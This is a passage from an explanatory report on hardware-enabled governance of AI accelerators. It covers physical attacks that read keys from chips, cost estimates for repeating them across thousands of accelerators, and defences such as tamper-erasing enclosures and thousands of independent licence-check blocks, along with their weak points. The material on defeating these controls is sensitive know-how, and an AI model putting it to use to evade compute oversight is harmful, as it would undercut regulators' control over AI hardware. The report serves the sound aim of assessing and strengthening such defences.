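Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) needed two test chips and about three days to make the map. They then read a section with 4,096 cells in about an hour, not counting the acid and polishing. In their white paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, they estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method and one to two days for each chip after that. Tarnovsky's attack followed the same pattern, with months of research first and then hours for each repeat.

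Two neighbouring cells in the RP2350 share a contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of them holds a 1. If one of the two rows is blank, the attacker gets the whole key, and Zonenberg and colleagues think one row will often be blank in real products. If both rows hold random 128-bit keys, the attacker learns only about a quarter of the bits for certain, and roughly 88 bits of uncertainty remain about each key. The team's first attempt to read the two rows separately failed, according to their conference slides. The attack also destroys the chip, and the team tested only one type of memory on one process.

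Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* confirms that a later revision of the chip does not fix the weakness, and describes the readout as painstaking and expensive. A manufacturer has an interest in describing it that way, but "expensive" is relative. The white paper gives a rate at the University of Washington of $200 an hour for the machine and $165 for staff. If "a few hours" of beam time means three, and the day of preparation means eight hours of staff time, one chip costs:

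3 × ($200 + $165) + 8 × $165 = $2,415

For 10,000 chips, that is about $24 million, very close to the estimate from Tarnovsky's figures. The agreement is partly luck, since it depends on how one counts the hours, but it suggests that a few thousand dollars is still a fair estimate for reading a key from one chip made on an older process.

Reading a key this way destroys the chip, so it would not help an owner who has to keep that same chip running. It could help him with a separate security chip, if he can replace the destroyed part with a substitute that holds the stolen key. IOActive's *New Academic Paper* (2025) concludes that products with a different secret in each device face no significant additional risk, but that products with a shared secret face a substantial one. IOActive had no reason to play down its own discovery, so this is good support for giving each AI chip its own key.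 Zonenberg and colleagues go further, recommending designs that do not need to store valuable, long-lived secrets at all.

### An enclosure that erases its keys

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator in an enclosure with a small processor that checks how the owner uses the accelerator. If sensors detected tampering, the device would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs reports. It could also permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

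Petrie and Aarne describe how the sensors could work. A fine conductor runs back and forth through the wall of the enclosure. A circuit measures the conductor's resistance or its capacity to hold charge, which change if someone drills through the wall. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors working when the owner unplugs the machine.

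The battery would have made the greatest difference in 2010, because Infineon's sensors worked only under power and were off while Tarnovsky opened the chip. A working enclosure would have erased the key before the acid reached the package. He could still have opened spare units to learn their layout, and he might have found a way through the wall that the sensors missed. But he could not have practised on the target, because a failed attempt would have erased its key.

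Wiping keys stops an owner from forging location reports but not from bypassing a licence check. To protect the check, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the attacker reaches it. Petrie and Aarne also consider a cheaper method that needs no battery. The chip derives a key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall and uses it to decrypt firmware that the accelerator needs. Damage to the wall destroys the key. But many devices would use the same firmware, so one leaked copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could unlock all of them.

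The size of the enclosure affects how well the attack scales. A larger enclosure is easier to design and can follow standard server rack dimensions, but defeating one gives the attacker access to more accelerators. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, so if the rack wall were the only barrier, reaching 10,000 accelerators would mean getting through about 139 walls instead of 10,000 individual enclosures. Small enclosures expose fewer accelerators at a time, but they have to let up to 1,200 watts of heat out of a sealed space, and technicians cannot open them to repair a fault.

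Petrie and Aarne write that nation-state attackers "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", but find it hard to estimate the cost per device. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that can withstand attacks by states, but expect that early versions may have to accept weaker security.

Existing products have an encouraging but short record. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. As of April 2025, nobody had publicly broken any of them. Researchers did break an older IBM device, but they exploited its software commands and did not have to get through its casing. None of this shows how well an enclosure around a large, hot accelerator would withstand a state laboratory with ion beams.

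### Thousands of separate checks

Petrie's September 2025 design would make an attacker repeat the work many times on each chip. He proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks over the accelerator, each controlling a small but necessary part of the computation, such as a switch that routes data. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, or 0.5 percent.

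Each block runs its own licence check, much like the one in Petrie's earlier firmware design, but with the public key built into the circuit. The other main change is that the block generates a random number and the regulator signs a licence for that number only, so an old licence does not work. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, and the block does not need fuses to record which licences the owner has used.

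Reading the public key would again gain an attacker nothing, and forcing a wire with a needle would override only one block. Petrie expects that he would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. The work then becomes:

hours = chips × blocks disabled per chip × time per edit

If an attacker had to disable 5,000 of the 10,000 blocks on each accelerator and each edit took one hour, attacking 10,000 accelerators would take 50 million hours and cost $17.5 billion at the 2010 rate. At one minute per edit, which would require a very high degree of automation, it would still cost about $292 million, nearly as much as the assumed price of the accelerators.

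Accidental damage would be a bigger problem for the attacker than the cost. Petrie wants designers to place the security transistors beside the ones that do useful work, so that a careless cut breaks both. If each edit had a one in a thousand chance of ruining the accelerator, fewer than 1 percent of accelerators would survive 5,000 edits. With only 1,000 blocks and 500 edits, about 61 percent would survive, so survival depends heavily on the number of blocks.

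This arithmetic holds only if the attacker must defeat the blocks one at a time. The blocks could all share a design mistake, and a brief change in the supply voltage could disturb many at once. An attacker might also find a way to compute on parts of the chip that no block controls, or steal the regulator's private key and license everything. Petrie's proposed defenses include several different block designs, randomly timed checks, detectors for voltage faults, and separate regulator keys for different batches of chips.

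Two of his alternative designs store secrets in antifuses, the kind of memory that Zonenberg and colleagues read. He recommends a different secret in each block, which would make the readout nearly useless, since the accelerator it unlocked would no longer work. A manufacturer that reused secrets across a product line to save effort would lose that protection.

Petrie treats an openly hostile state with physical access as the "ambitious" case for his design. Such a state might help design or manufacture the chips, or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. He also warns that a flaw in the blocks could lock out legitimate users. His paper describes the design but reports no tests on a chip, and nobody appears to have published an attempt to break a chip that uses it. Chips already in use could not benefit, because the blocks have to be part of the silicon. Petrie and Aarne estimate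 that accelerators with built-in security hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counted from when a manufacturer starts work.
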